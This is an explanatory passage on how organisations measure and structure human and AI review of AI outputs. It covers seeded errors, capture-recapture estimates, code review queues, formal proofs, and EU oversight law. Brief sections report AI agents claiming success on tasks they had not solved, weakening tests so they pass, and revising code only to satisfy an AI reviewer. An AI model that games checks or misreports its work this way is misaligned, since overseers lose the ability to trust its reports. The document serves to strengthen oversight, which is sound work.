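If a sample of k outputs contains no errors, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/k), or about 3 ÷ k. Showing that fewer than one output in 1,000 is wrong would therefore take an error-free sample of about 3,000.

This limit assumes that the second reviewer catches every error. If they catch only 60%, a clean sample of 300 shows only that the error rate is below about 1.7%. The second reviewer should have more time than the original reviewer and full access to the source material. Lijo recommends that they not know whether a person or an AI did the work.

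A clean sample of accepted outputs doesn't prove that the review achieved anything, because an excellent AI system would produce one without a reviewer. To judge the reviewers, the organisation also needs to know how many errors they caught. Suppose they caught 100 errors in 10,000 outputs and accepted the other 9,900. If a recheck of 300 accepted outputs finds 3 errors, that suggests the reviewers missed about 99 errors in total and caught about 50% of all errors. The sample is too small for a precise estimate. The true error rate among accepted outputs could be anywhere from 0.2% to 2.9%, so the detection rate could be anywhere from 26% to 83%.

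*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing cases in which people agreed with the AI, to look for rubber-stamping. Auditing a smaller sample of edits and rejections is also worthwhile because it reveals needless changes.

### Repeating the work without the draft

A person who rechecks an accepted draft can be misled by it just as the first reviewer was. In a blind second review, someone does the task from the source material without seeing the AI's output or the first reviewer's decision. The organisation then compares the two results.

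Suppose a second person extracts 200 values from company reports, and 24 differ from the accepted values. A third person checks those 24 against the reports and finds that the accepted value was wrong in 14, the second person was wrong in 8, and the definition allowed both answers in 2. At least 7% of the accepted values were therefore wrong, with a 95% interval of about 4% to 11%. If an ordinary recheck of the same 200 values had found only 6 errors, seeing the draft probably contributed to the checker missing the other 8.

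The comparison misses any error that both people made, for example because they misread the same definition. The third person should also check some cases where the two answers matched.

This method takes as much work as doing the task without AI, so it suits small samples. It works best for values, categories and recommendations, which are easy to compare. For longer texts, the second person could instead list the facts and advice the text must contain, because two good letters to the same patient will differ. Where reviewers already record their own judgement before they see the AI's suggestion, the organisation gets much of this comparison without extra work.

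### Estimating unseen errors from two reviewers

An organization can also estimate how many errors its reviewers miss by having two people review the same outputs separately. Suppose one finds 30 errors, the other finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. The first reviewer found 18 of the second reviewer's 24, or 75%. If the first reviewer's 30 errors are also 75% of all the errors, the total is 40. The two reviewers found 36 different errors between them, so both missed about 4.

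The mathematician George Pólya proposed this calculation for proofreaders in 1975. Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, derives it as follows. If there are e errors and the two readers catch shares p and q of them, they find about a = p·e and b = q·e errors. If they work independently, they have about c = p·q·e errors in common. Multiplying a by b and dividing by c cancels the unknown p and q:

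e ≈ a·b ÷ c = 30 × 24 ÷ 18 = 40

Together the two reviewers found 36 different errors (30 + 24 − 18), so about four of the estimated 40 remain. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) uses a correction for small samples that adds one to each count and subtracts one from the result. In this example, the corrected estimate is 39.8 errors in total.

Ecologists use the same idea, called capture-recapture, to count animals by catching, marking and recatching them. It has been part of software inspection since 1992, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (2004). *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models* compared such estimates with the actual numbers of software defects and found that the estimates tended to be too low, especially with fewer than four inspectors.

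AI drafts are likely to cause the same problem, because both reviewers read the same fluent text. Suppose a draft has 60 errors, and 20 of them are omissions that neither reviewer notices. If the reviewers find 30 and 24 of the other 40, with 18 in common, the formula still gives 40. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reports a test of two AI reviewers on 150 known errors. At least one reviewer found 85, and both found 35, so their separate totals add up to 120. The formula's estimate is highest if each found 60, but even then it is only 60 × 60 ÷ 35, or about 103.

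The estimate can also be too high. If the second reviewer's list includes six false alarms as well as the 24 real errors, the formula gives 30 × 30 ÷ 18, or 50. Someone has to remove the false alarms before doing the calculation.

Pairing a person with an AI reviewer can also inflate the estimate. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) looked at reviews of the instruction files that programmers write for AI agents. AI reviewers commented much more than people on formatting and much less on missing content. When two reviewers look for different things, their lists overlap very little, so the formula overestimates how many errors remain.

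### Acting on the results

An organisation should decide what results would make it stop before it runs the first test, because a pause is easier to argue away once people depend on the workflow. Suppose a team wants reviewers to catch at least 70% of errors, and wants fewer than 1% of accepted outputs to be wrong. Its rules might look like this:

| Result | 95% interval | Response |
|---|---|---|
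| 45 of 60 seeded errors caught | 63% to 84% | Continue, but keep testing, because the true rate could still be below 70% |
| 30 of 60 seeded errors caught | 38% to 62% | Pause, and recheck what the team accepted since the last good result |
| No errors in 300 accepted outputs | 0% to about 1% | Continue |
| 9 errors in 300 accepted outputs | 1.4% to 5.6% | Pause, and look for a shared cause |
| A missed error that could have killed someone | – | Hold outputs of that kind until someone finds out why |

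These rules let the work continue until there is good evidence of a problem. For dangerous work, the organisation should reverse this and release nothing until there is good evidence that the review is adequate. That takes much more testing. If reviewers catch 75% of seeded errors, the team needs to have seeded more than 300 errors to be confident that the true catch rate is above 70%.

A threshold for the detection rate alone can mislead when the AI improves. Lijo models a reviewer who weighs the minutes spent checking against the minutes lost later to a missed error. In one example, the reviewer needs an average of 5 minutes to find an error and 10 to fix it, while a missed error takes up 600 minutes later. If the AI's error rate drops from 10% to 2%, the best policy cuts checking time from about 12 minutes to 4. The detection rate then falls from about 92% to 58%, but errors still get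 through in about 0.85% of outputs. The figures come from a formula, not from observation, but they are a good reason to limit the errors that remain after review as well as setting a threshold for the detection rate.

The review needs to be measured again after every change of model and after any major change to the instructions, the source material or the reviewer's screen. A new model may make fewer familiar errors but more of a kind that nobody has learned to look for. Old accuracy figures can also mislead reviewers. In an experiment by Lijo, an AI reviewer checked nine figures in each AI-drafted brief. When its instructions gave an error rate ten times too low, it checked seven fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. People may react differently, but it is safer to withdraw the old figure when the model changes,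 and to review and recheck more outputs until there is a new one.

Reviewers' behaviour can change over time, so regular tests are worthwhile even if the software has not changed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2018 study by Stevenson in which judges in Kentucky adjusted their decisions in response to a risk tool's recommendations, then gradually returned to their earlier habits.

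Reviewers should learn immediately when they miss a seeded error and see the source passage that shows the mistake. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* proposes a break, a change of task or retraining as possible responses to a miss. Under EU rules, airport screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before they return to screening.

Individual scores need a lot of data before they can justify such consequences. At the European airport, scores needed an average of 214 planted images per screener to reach the reliability that Buser and colleagues recommend for decisions about individuals. Someone who reviews 50 outputs a day, 2% of them with seeded errors, would need 214 working days to see that many. Results for the whole team, broken down by type of error, are useful much sooner.

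Testing reviewers with seeded errors is also a form of workplace surveillance, and managers may be tempted to use the results for purposes other than measuring the review. If pay or promotion depends on the score, reviewers have a reason to learn what seeded errors look like instead of checking properly. The organisation should at least tell reviewers that the queue contains seeded errors and how it will use the results.

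### Why accepted drafts are not correct answers

Acceptance shows only that a reviewer didn't object, which is a problem for organisations that want to use their accepted drafts, often thousands of them, to evaluate or train the next AI system. Team B accepted 990 outputs, of which 92 were wrong. If the team used all 990 as an answer key, its current system would score 100% because it wrote the answers. A perfect replacement would score only 91% because it would disagree with the 92 wrong ones, so the team would keep the worse system.

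Training on accepted drafts can also pass on the errors that reviewers tend to miss. If reviewers rarely notice omissions, the next system learns from texts with those omissions, and the same reviewers then check its work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* warns of another risk when developers treat approval as a sign of success. Tired people approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, so a system trained on their approvals may produce more such summaries and make careful review even harder. The paper does not demonstrate this effect in a working system.

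It is better to evaluate with answers from blind second reviews, with a third person settling disagreements, and to keep those cases out of the training data. The organisation can train on outputs that someone has rechecked, and should record how thorough each check was. It also needs to separate corrections from changes of style in the edits. Seeded errors must stay out of both the evaluation and training data, or the next system may learn a mistake invented for a test.

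## Reviewing code and research that arrive faster than people can read

Planted errors and second readings can show how well people check, but they don't give reviewers more time to read, which software teams already lack. A developer usually submits a change as a pull request, which shows the lines of code added and removed. A colleague reads it and asks for revisions or approves it, and the approved change joins the shared code. According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*, AI generated 25% of Google's new code in October 2024, 50% by autumn 2025, and has since reached 75%. Google says its developers review this code.

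### What happens to the extra code

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used records of code changes, tasks and meetings to study how AI coding tools changed work at 718 firms. Because the firms adopted the tools at different times, the researchers could separate the tools' effects from general trends. Developers became more productive at coding, but the firms' software output rose by less. Where firms adopted AI agents, review times rose, a larger share of changes needed revision, and reviews contained more comments.

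That pattern could mean that the code was worse, that the changes were harder to follow, or that reviewers took more care. It doesn't show how many defects reached users, because a reviewer can leave six comments on a change and still miss a serious error. The exact estimates may also have changed, since Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, describes a November update with 445 million recorded events from 720,542 engineers.

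Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, also found that much of the gain disappears before release. Across four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately but total use did not rise at all. They put the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A standard formula shows what this implies. If A is AI effort, H is human effort, both start at 1, and the two carry equal weight (an assumption made here for simplicity), then:

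output = (½·A⁻³ + ½·H⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 is 1 − 1/0.25. Doubling AI effort while human effort stays the same raises output by 21%. A tenfold increase raises it by 26%, and any further increase adds less than a percentage point. The estimate does not isolate review, because human effort here also includes planning and releasing software.

Managers can make the shortage worse by setting targets for approved changes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. A team can meet such a target by writing more useful code, but it can also split the same code into more pull requests or approve it less carefully.

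Google DeepMind's figures show that a headline number may reveal little about review. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that AI has not significantly accelerated the company's AI research overall, and that people remain involved even where AI has taken over parts of the work. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

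A developer can steer a change without reviewing it, for example by telling an agent to try a different approach and then not reading the final code. A person can also check work without having contributed to it, so the other 12% of changes may have been reviewed carefully. The figure also doesn't show how long anyone spent reading or what they caught. To judge what reviewers catch, readers would need Google to publish a detection rate, or at least the share of approved changes that later caused a fault.

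Company-wide averages also hide large differences between tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI figures in which agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model). A team that applied one error rate to both would spend too much time reviewing the checks and too little reviewing the inference code.

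### Smaller changes and a limit on the queue

A team can respond by making each change smaller and limiting how many may wait for review. The limit matters because delays grow sharply as reviewers approach their capacity. Suppose a team can review 40 changes a day and changes arrive at random. If the team works like a single desk with a queue, the average time from submission to decision is:

1 ÷ (40 − changes arriving per day)

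With 32 changes a day, that is an eighth of a day, or one working hour. With 38 it is half a day, and with 39 a full day. If AI raises the number to 50, the queue keeps growing by 10 changes a day. After 20 working days, 200 changes are waiting, which is five days' work.

The team could limit the queue to 80 waiting changes, or two days' work. Once the queue is full, nobody can submit more until reviewers clear some, so developers have a reason to help with reviewing. The limit keeps waiting times short by slowing writing to the speed of review. It doesn't make review faster, and managers who bought AI tools to double output may not accept it.

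Reviewers can also get the queue below the limit by approving changes without reading them, so the team should measure how often reviewers catch errors as well as how long changes wait.

Small changes are easier to understand, and developers can undo one without losing the others. But ten changes of 100 lines contain as much code as one of 1,000, and some errors appear only when the changes are combined. For example, an online shop might store prices in euros. One change converts the stored prices to cents, and its reviewer sees correct arithmetic. Another adds an invoice that prints the stored price with a euro sign, and its reviewer sees nothing wrong because they think prices are still stored in euros. With both changes in place, the invoice bills a customer €4,999 for a €49.99 jacket.

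For this reason, one person should review the plan for the whole project before agents write the parts, and someone should test the parts together before release. The plan for the shop would list every place that uses a price, including the invoice.

### An AI reviewer that comments first

Many teams now have an AI system comment on each code change before a person looks at it. The system can read every line of every change within minutes, which no human team can do. Jellyfish, which sells software for measuring engineering work, gave an AI code reviewer to 18 of its engineers and reports that their pull request throughput more than doubled.

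That result is weak evidence of the quality of the review, because a reviewer that approved everything immediately would also raise throughput. Jellyfish attributes the increase to engineers shipping code differently, and states that they did not write more of it. It reports neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate.

The share of an AI reviewer's comments that developers act on shows whether the comments are useful, but it leaves out every error the reviewer didn't comment on. A reviewer that made only one comment a week could score 100% if developers acted on each one. To measure how many errors an AI reviewer catches, evaluators need to test it on known errors, as they would a human reviewer, and include some that were found only after release.

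Even a good detection rate can be misleading if the AI reviewer tends to make the same mistakes as the AI that wrote the code. Suppose agents' changes contain 100 errors. Sixty are slips, such as leaving out a check for an empty list. The other 40 come from misunderstanding the request, and the AI reviewer tends to misunderstand it in the same way. Say the AI reviewer catches 70% of the slips but only 5% of the misunderstandings. The table shows how many errors would remain if the team added more AI reviewers and each caught the same shares of the errors that earlier reviewers missed.

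| AI reviewers | Slips left | Misunderstandings left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 40 |
| One | 18 | 38 |
| Three | about 2 | about 34 |

The third reviewer finds almost no new errors, because few slips remain. On a test that contained only slips, the three reviewers' combined detection rate would be 97%, even though they miss 36 of the 100 errors in the code.

There is good evidence that AI reviewers share opinions, though it comes from reviews of scientific papers. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) had AI agents based on GPT-5.1 and Claude review 60 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading AI conference. The AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with those of human reviewers. The AI reviewers also repeated phrases. "How does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while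 the most common phrases in the conference's own reviews appeared in fewer than 1%.

Because AI reviewers tend to agree with each other, a second AI opinion adds less than a team might expect, even when the model comes from a different company. Agreement alone doesn't prove that the reviewers were wrong, since two good reviewers should often agree.

Baumann and colleagues also had a language model rewrite papers in response to their AI reviews. AI reviewers scored the new versions 0.45 points higher, although the researchers had added no new science. Similarly, coding agents often revise their code until an AI reviewer has no more objections. Some of those revisions fix real defects, but others may only make the code look better to that reviewer, so its final approval is weaker evidence about the code's quality than its first reaction.

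If the agents in the loop have already fixed the obvious slips, the errors left for the human reviewer are rarer and so easier to miss, especially after the AI reviewer reports no problems. In the example above, the human reviewer's time is best spent looking for misunderstandings by reading the original request and checking the code against it.

A team can make the AI reviewer more independent by giving it the original request and withholding the writing agent's explanation of its work. The team can also use tools that work differently, such as programs that check whether every function receives the type of data it expects. These tools don't understand the request either, but they don't share a language model's tendencies.

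### Something smaller to check

A reviewer can check a shorter description of what the code must do, instead of reading all the code, and let a computer compare the code with that description. The most common kind of description is a set of tests, each of which runs the program on an example and compares the result with the right answer.

Jarmak describes a reviewer who has a short list of changes and a full set of passed tests but still may not know whether the tests exercised the behaviour that mattered. Reviewers can't rely on an agent's own view of its work either. In one set of trials that Jarmak presents, covering 50 tasks and four models, one model submitted work every time, but an external check found that it had solved the task in only 44% of its trials.

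An agent might write a program that refunds customers, along with a test in which a customer who paid €50 gets €20 back. The test passes, but nobody has tried two €30 refunds on the same order, and the program pays out both. A reviewer who reads only the code may get lost in the details of the payment system, while one who reads the tests can see within a minute that none of them includes a second refund.

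A general rule covers more cases than examples can. The reviewer could write that the total refunded on an order must never exceed the amount paid. Software can then test thousands of random refund sequences to find one that breaks the rule. For some programs, it is possible to prove that no sequence breaks it.

The rule is short enough to check carefully, but a program that refuses every refund would satisfy it. The reviewer needs a second rule requiring the program to pay any valid request up to the amount that remains. Checking a specification therefore differs from checking code, because the reviewer has to ask which bad programs would still pass.

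A person, or at least a different AI system, should write the rules and the most important tests, because an agent that misunderstood the request will write tests that confirm its misunderstanding. The agent should not be able to change the tests, because it could make a failing test pass by weakening it. Reviewers should also check that the tests ran on the exact version of the code they are approving.

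This approach suits refunds, where people can state precisely what they want. It is much less useful for a request such as "make the checkout page easier to use". A computer can confirm that the page loads in under a second, but a person still has to try the page to judge whether it is easier to use.

### A proof that a computer has checked

Mathematics takes the idea furthest, because a computer can check every step of a proof. In October 2026 an OpenAI system refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption behind many results about how hard other problems are. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reports that the refutation came with a proof in Lean, a language for writing proofs that software can check.

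The hypothesis concerns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle has n variables, each either true or false, and a list of conditions such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". Each condition offers up to three options, at least one of which must hold. The task is to decide whether some setting of the variables satisfies every condition. Trying all the settings takes about 2ⁿ steps, which is more than a million for 20 variables and more than a trillion for 40.

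Faster methods exist, but the hypothesis was that none could be dramatically faster. More precisely, it was that for some number δ greater than zero, no algorithm solves every 3-SAT puzzle in about 2^(δn) steps. Refuting it requires showing that for every δ greater than zero, however small, some algorithm does. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026), a separate refutation, states a result of this kind in its title. The "o(n)" is an exponent that becomes a smaller and smaller fraction of n as n grows.

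Lean checks that each step of a proof follows from the steps before it. If it accepts the proof, nobody has to read thousands of lines to find out whether the formal statement is true. But Lean cannot tell whether that statement is the one people had in mind. A person has to read the statement and the definitions it uses, because a small slip could turn it into something true but unremarkable. These are four slips that a reviewer would look for in any formal refutation of the hypothesis:

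| What the formal statement says by mistake | Why a proof of it would refute nothing |
|---|---|
| The algorithm works for some δ below 1, instead of for every δ above 0 | Researchers have known such algorithms since the 1980s |
| n is the length of the puzzle in bits, instead of the number of variables | Trying every setting is already fast enough by this measure |
| Each condition has at most two options | Fast algorithms for this easier puzzle are well known |
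| The number of steps is a separate quantity with no tie to the algorithm | Anyone could pair a slow algorithm with a small number |

The second slip is the least obvious. A puzzle must name each of its variables at least once, and the names get longer as the number of variables grows. With 1,000 variables, each name takes about 10 bits, so the puzzle is at least about 10,000 bits long. Trying all the settings takes 2^1,000 steps, so the exponent is at most a tenth of the puzzle's length. With a million variables, each name takes about 20 bits, and the exponent is at most a twentieth of the length. The fraction shrinks towards zero as variables are added, which is what the mistaken statement requires. Lean would accept the proof, and every step would be correct.

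The reviewer also has to check that the proof doesn't rely on an extra assumption. A single Lean command lists everything a proof assumes, including any step its writer left unfinished.

All this is far less work than reading the proof, but it takes someone who knows the subject well. For the Exponential Time Hypothesis, Fortnow reports that researchers posted simpler proofs within days, and Anthropic's model had found the core algorithm separately, on October 16. This also supports the formal version, because people who work out a proof themselves start from the ordinary meaning of the hypothesis and would notice if the formal version meant something else.

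A correct formal statement can still mislead someone who reads too much into it. The refutation describes what happens as n grows without limit. It does not give the running time on a puzzle with 500 variables, so an engineer who wants to use the algorithm has to measure it.

### Research without a proof checker

Most research has no equivalent of Lean. In the social sciences, the closest equivalent is to run the original researchers' code on their data and check whether it produces the published numbers. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, tested how well people do this with and without AI. They randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams and gave each team seven hours with a published study. Each event used studies in which the organisers had already found coding errors.

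Some teams worked without AI, some could use ChatGPT as they liked, and some were AI-led. People in the AI-led teams were not allowed to read the article, code or data, and had to pass everything to ChatGPT and follow its guidance. All the teams had to reproduce selected results, look for errors and suggest two further analyses to test whether the findings held up. The researchers counted an error as major if it could affect the study's claims.

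| | People only | People with AI | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Suggested two good further analyses | 88% | 86% | 63% |

People with AI assistance reproduced the results about as often as people without it, but they found fewer than half as many major errors. The difference in major errors is unlikely to be due to chance, but the differences in minor errors could be. An organisation that counted only successful reproductions would have concluded that AI assistance did no harm.

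Reproducing a number shows that the code produces it, but the code may still be wrong. If a study merges two datasets incorrectly, anyone who runs its code will get the same wrong result and can report a successful reproduction. Similarly, faulty software can pass a test that checks the wrong thing.

It isn't clear why the teams with AI found fewer major errors. They may have left too much of the reading to ChatGPT. But among these teams, the ones that used it less found fewer errors, though there were too few teams for a reliable comparison. Brodeur and colleagues also suggest that people may have felt less responsible for the result when an AI was involved.

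The events took place between February and November 2024, with GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Current systems are far more capable, so the 37% doesn't show how well an AI-led check could do now. The rule against reading the article also weakened the AI-led teams, and a sensible organisation would not impose it. The result for people working with AI is more relevant to current practice, but someone should repeat the experiment with newer models.

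Even the old models might have saved money on a first pass. Brodeur and colleagues cite an average cost of about $365 to reproduce a study from a leading economics journal, or $36,500 for 100 studies. If AI had reproduced 37 of them at negligible cost, it would have saved $13,505. But the AI-led teams found only about one major error for every four studies, so people would still have had to check those 37 for errors.

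### Judging which research is worth pursuing

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's researchers now contribute code faster and run more experiments, and its agents can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still decide which ideas and results to pursue. These are some of the most important decisions in research, and they can't be checked by rerunning code. As the number of results grows, this judgement becomes the bottleneck, so it would help if AI could make a first selection.

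Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested this in *TASTE* by asking AI models which proposal was better in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The best model agreed with the experts on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for people. With only 92 pairs, the 95% interval for the model is about 50% to 69%, so the result is compatible with guessing. The 60% may also overstate the model's ability, because the highest of several scores is partly due to luck.

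Newer models did no better when Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. Random guessing would usually score between about 40% and 60% on 92 pairs, so a result slightly below half does not necessarily mean that a model tends to choose bad research. But the ability of these models to solve very hard problems elsewhere does not show that they can judge which problems are worth solving.

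The human figure is also a reason for caution, because people would disagree with the experts' verdict on nearly a quarter of the pairs, and no later event has shown who was right. A reviewer of proposals can't have a detection rate in the same sense as a reviewer of invoices. The organisation can only compare reviewers with each other or wait to see how the projects turn out.

AI reviews of finished papers do somewhat better, but still worse than human reviews. Baumann and colleagues looked at 8,015 ICLR papers that had received at least one human review and at least one that a detection tool classed as AI-generated. When they compared accepted papers with rejected ones, the accepted paper had the higher average human score 82% of the time and the higher average AI score 71% of the time. Part of the gap may arise because most papers had more human reviews than AI ones, and an average of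 several scores is steadier than a single score. The comparison also uses acceptance as its standard, which is only the conference's opinion of a paper.

When researchers can agree on a measurement in advance, they can judge the result instead of the argument for it. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked AI agents to invent a new method of training models and compared the results with a method from a recent paper by human researchers, which the agents had never seen. The agents' experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, and their best attempts achieved 15% of the human method's improvement.

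A research team that receives more AI-written reports than it can read could use the same approach. Before an agent starts, someone writes down the claim it is to test, the measurement that will settle it and the result that would count as failure. Afterwards, the reviewer checks that the agent kept to that measurement, then has someone run the final code on data the agent has never had access to. If the numbers don't match, the reviewer can consult the record of the agent's steps. Reports that fail this check need no further reading, and the reviewer can use the time saved to judge whether the successful ones matter.

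## Who answers for an accepted output

When a reviewer accepts AI-generated output, it becomes a statement by a person or an organisation. Colleagues can reasonably treat an accepted AI-written research report as the team's own finding. Likewise, a patient who receives a reply with a doctor's name under it takes it as the doctor's advice, even if an AI wrote the first draft.

*Human-in-the-loop*, a comment by the law firm Macfarlanes on AI in legal work, compares AI to a junior colleague whose drafts an experienced lawyer must review and validate. The comparison fits the duty to check, but not what happens after an error. A junior can explain where a citation came from and has a career to lose. An AI system can also produce an explanation, but someone must check that too, and nobody can discipline the system. Whoever accepts its work therefore also takes on the responsibility a junior would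 have carried.

### Blame without control

A reviewer deserves responsibility for an error only if they had the means to find it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that blame for a failure in an automated system often falls on the nearest person, even if that person had little control over it. The title compares this person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. By taking the blame, the human operator protects the technology and the people behind it.

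One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators had to infer it from a tank that stayed full throughout the accident. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspaper headlines blamed human error, but the plant's managers had known for weeks about the clogging that set off the accident and had chosen not to shut down the reactor to fix it.

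Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects to judging their actions without considering the control room's design and the managers' decisions. Her evidence is a few famous accidents and their press coverage, so it shows that blame can be misplaced but not how often it is.

A reviewer of finished text usually has more control than an operator in an emergency, because they can safely reject the text. But other people choose the AI system, the length of the queue and what appears on the screen. At San Diego, the software by default ended drafts with a line naming a person as the reviewer before anyone had reviewed them. If a hurried doctor sends a wrong draft with that line in it, the error looks like one person's carelessness.

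### Why a name can still help

The main reply to Elish is that people check more carefully when they will have to answer for the result. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, list accountability among the factors psychologists have linked to automation bias. They cite a 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, who found less automation bias among people held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. Ordinary users in the survey by Kelley and colleagues also often cited their responsibility to other people as a reason for checking.

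The two arguments are compatible, as an extension of Dell'Acqua's model of reviewers' effort shows. Suppose an error costs the reviewer 1 in lost reward and a further B in blame. A check costs C in effort and catches a share d of errors. If p is the chance that the output is wrong, checking is worth the reviewer's effort when

p·d·(1 + B) > C

With C = 0.1, no blame and a perfect check, the reviewer checks any output with more than a 10% chance of error. If B is 1, the threshold falls to 5%, so blame makes checking more likely. But if B is still 1 and the reviewer can't see the source, so that a check catches only a tenth of errors, the threshold rises to 50%. The reviewer would then accept most outputs unchecked and take the blame for errors they had little chance of finding.

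Like rewards, blame should cover needless changes as well as missed errors. After an error, it is fairer and more useful to ask who could have prevented it:

| Why the error got through | Who could have prevented it |
|---|---|
| The reviewer had the source and enough time, but did not check | The reviewer |
| The screen showed only the output | Whoever designed the workflow |
| The queue left 20 seconds for a ten-minute check | The manager who set the workload |
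| The reviewer didn't know the subject | The manager who assigned the work |
| The supplier changed the model without notice | The supplier |

More than one row can apply, and someone who received the wrong dose should not have to work out which ones do. The organisation that sent the advice should put the harm right first, then settle responsibility internally and with its suppliers.

### What the EU AI Act requires of oversight

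The EU's AI Act also divides responsibility between the people who build a system and the people who use it. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include many of those used in hiring, education and credit. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must design such a system so that the people overseeing it can:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
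- interpret its output correctly
- remain aware of automation bias
- disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely

The European Commission's *Article 26* places a matching duty on deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article mentions time to review, though "support" could reasonably include it.

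The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Before anyone acts on a match, at least two competent people must verify it separately. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, migration, border and asylum work if they consider it disproportionate.

None of these duties applies yet. The law firm Cooley explains that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them because the technical standards were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI used as a safety component in regulated products such as medical devices.

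Article 14's rule on automation bias may achieve little. It requires providers to make overseers aware of the bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier point out that deployers control many of its causes, such as workload and training. A provider might just add a warning to the instructions. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a warning alone should not be enough, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, and that deployers should share the duty.

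A breach would also be hard to prove. One wrong decision is rarely enough to prove automation bias, and people may disagree about whether the decision was wrong. Suppose a hiring system's provider promises that women's selection rate will be at least 80% of men's. If the system picks three of ten women and four of ten men, the ratio is 75%, which breaks the promise. The employer may still consider the selection fair, and a court would apply discrimination law, not the provider's figure. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts, who could examine how the review worked and check the time stamps for suspiciously quick decisions.

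A promise of human review can take a system out of the high-risk category. One exemption covers certain systems that are not meant to replace or influence an earlier human assessment "without proper human review". The provider decides whether its system qualifies, but must register it in an EU database either way. The exemption does not address automation bias, so a system could be exempt from the oversight rules because of a review that rarely changes anything.

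### Published text that needs no AI label

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the same law has required organisations to label AI-generated or AI-altered text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, such as a newspaper's summary of a council decision or a weather warning on social media. The rule does not cover private correspondence, such as replies to patients.

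The label is unnecessary if someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing the text and either a person has reviewed it or an editor has had control over it. The European Commission (2026), in its July guidelines, defines human review as a deliberate examination of the substance by someone who knows the subject. The reviewer must at least check the facts. An editor must have the authority to approve, alter or reject the text on substantive grounds. Correcting the spelling, running an automated check or approving the text after a quick glance does not count.

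The person who reviews an output may not be the party responsible for it. For example, an editor-in-chief can check an article while the newspaper's publisher is legally responsible for it. The publisher should make it easy to find out who is responsible and how to contact them.

The exemption ends if AI makes a substantive change after the review. An organisation should therefore finish any AI polishing before the reviewer starts, or send the text back for another review afterwards. This rule is sensible for any AI output, even where the law doesn't require it.

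A breach can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. It isn't obvious how a publisher would prove that a review took place. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published in June 2026, offers a voluntary way to show compliance. Media companies that sign it can rely on their existing editorial procedures. Other signatories must identify the responsible person or organisation and describe their review procedures and staff.

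The code does not require a record of each review. That spares small publishers a lot of paperwork and leaves newsrooms free to protect their sources. However, the European Commission states that an editorial policy alone does not satisfy the exemption. A publisher that keeps only a policy on file could struggle to show that anyone checked the facts in a particular article.

### Decisions about people

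Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, the rules for a decision about an individual depend partly on how much a human contributed to it. Article 22 applies when such a decision rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The law prohibits these decisions in principle, and Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* notes that the person affected doesn't have to object first. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's consent.

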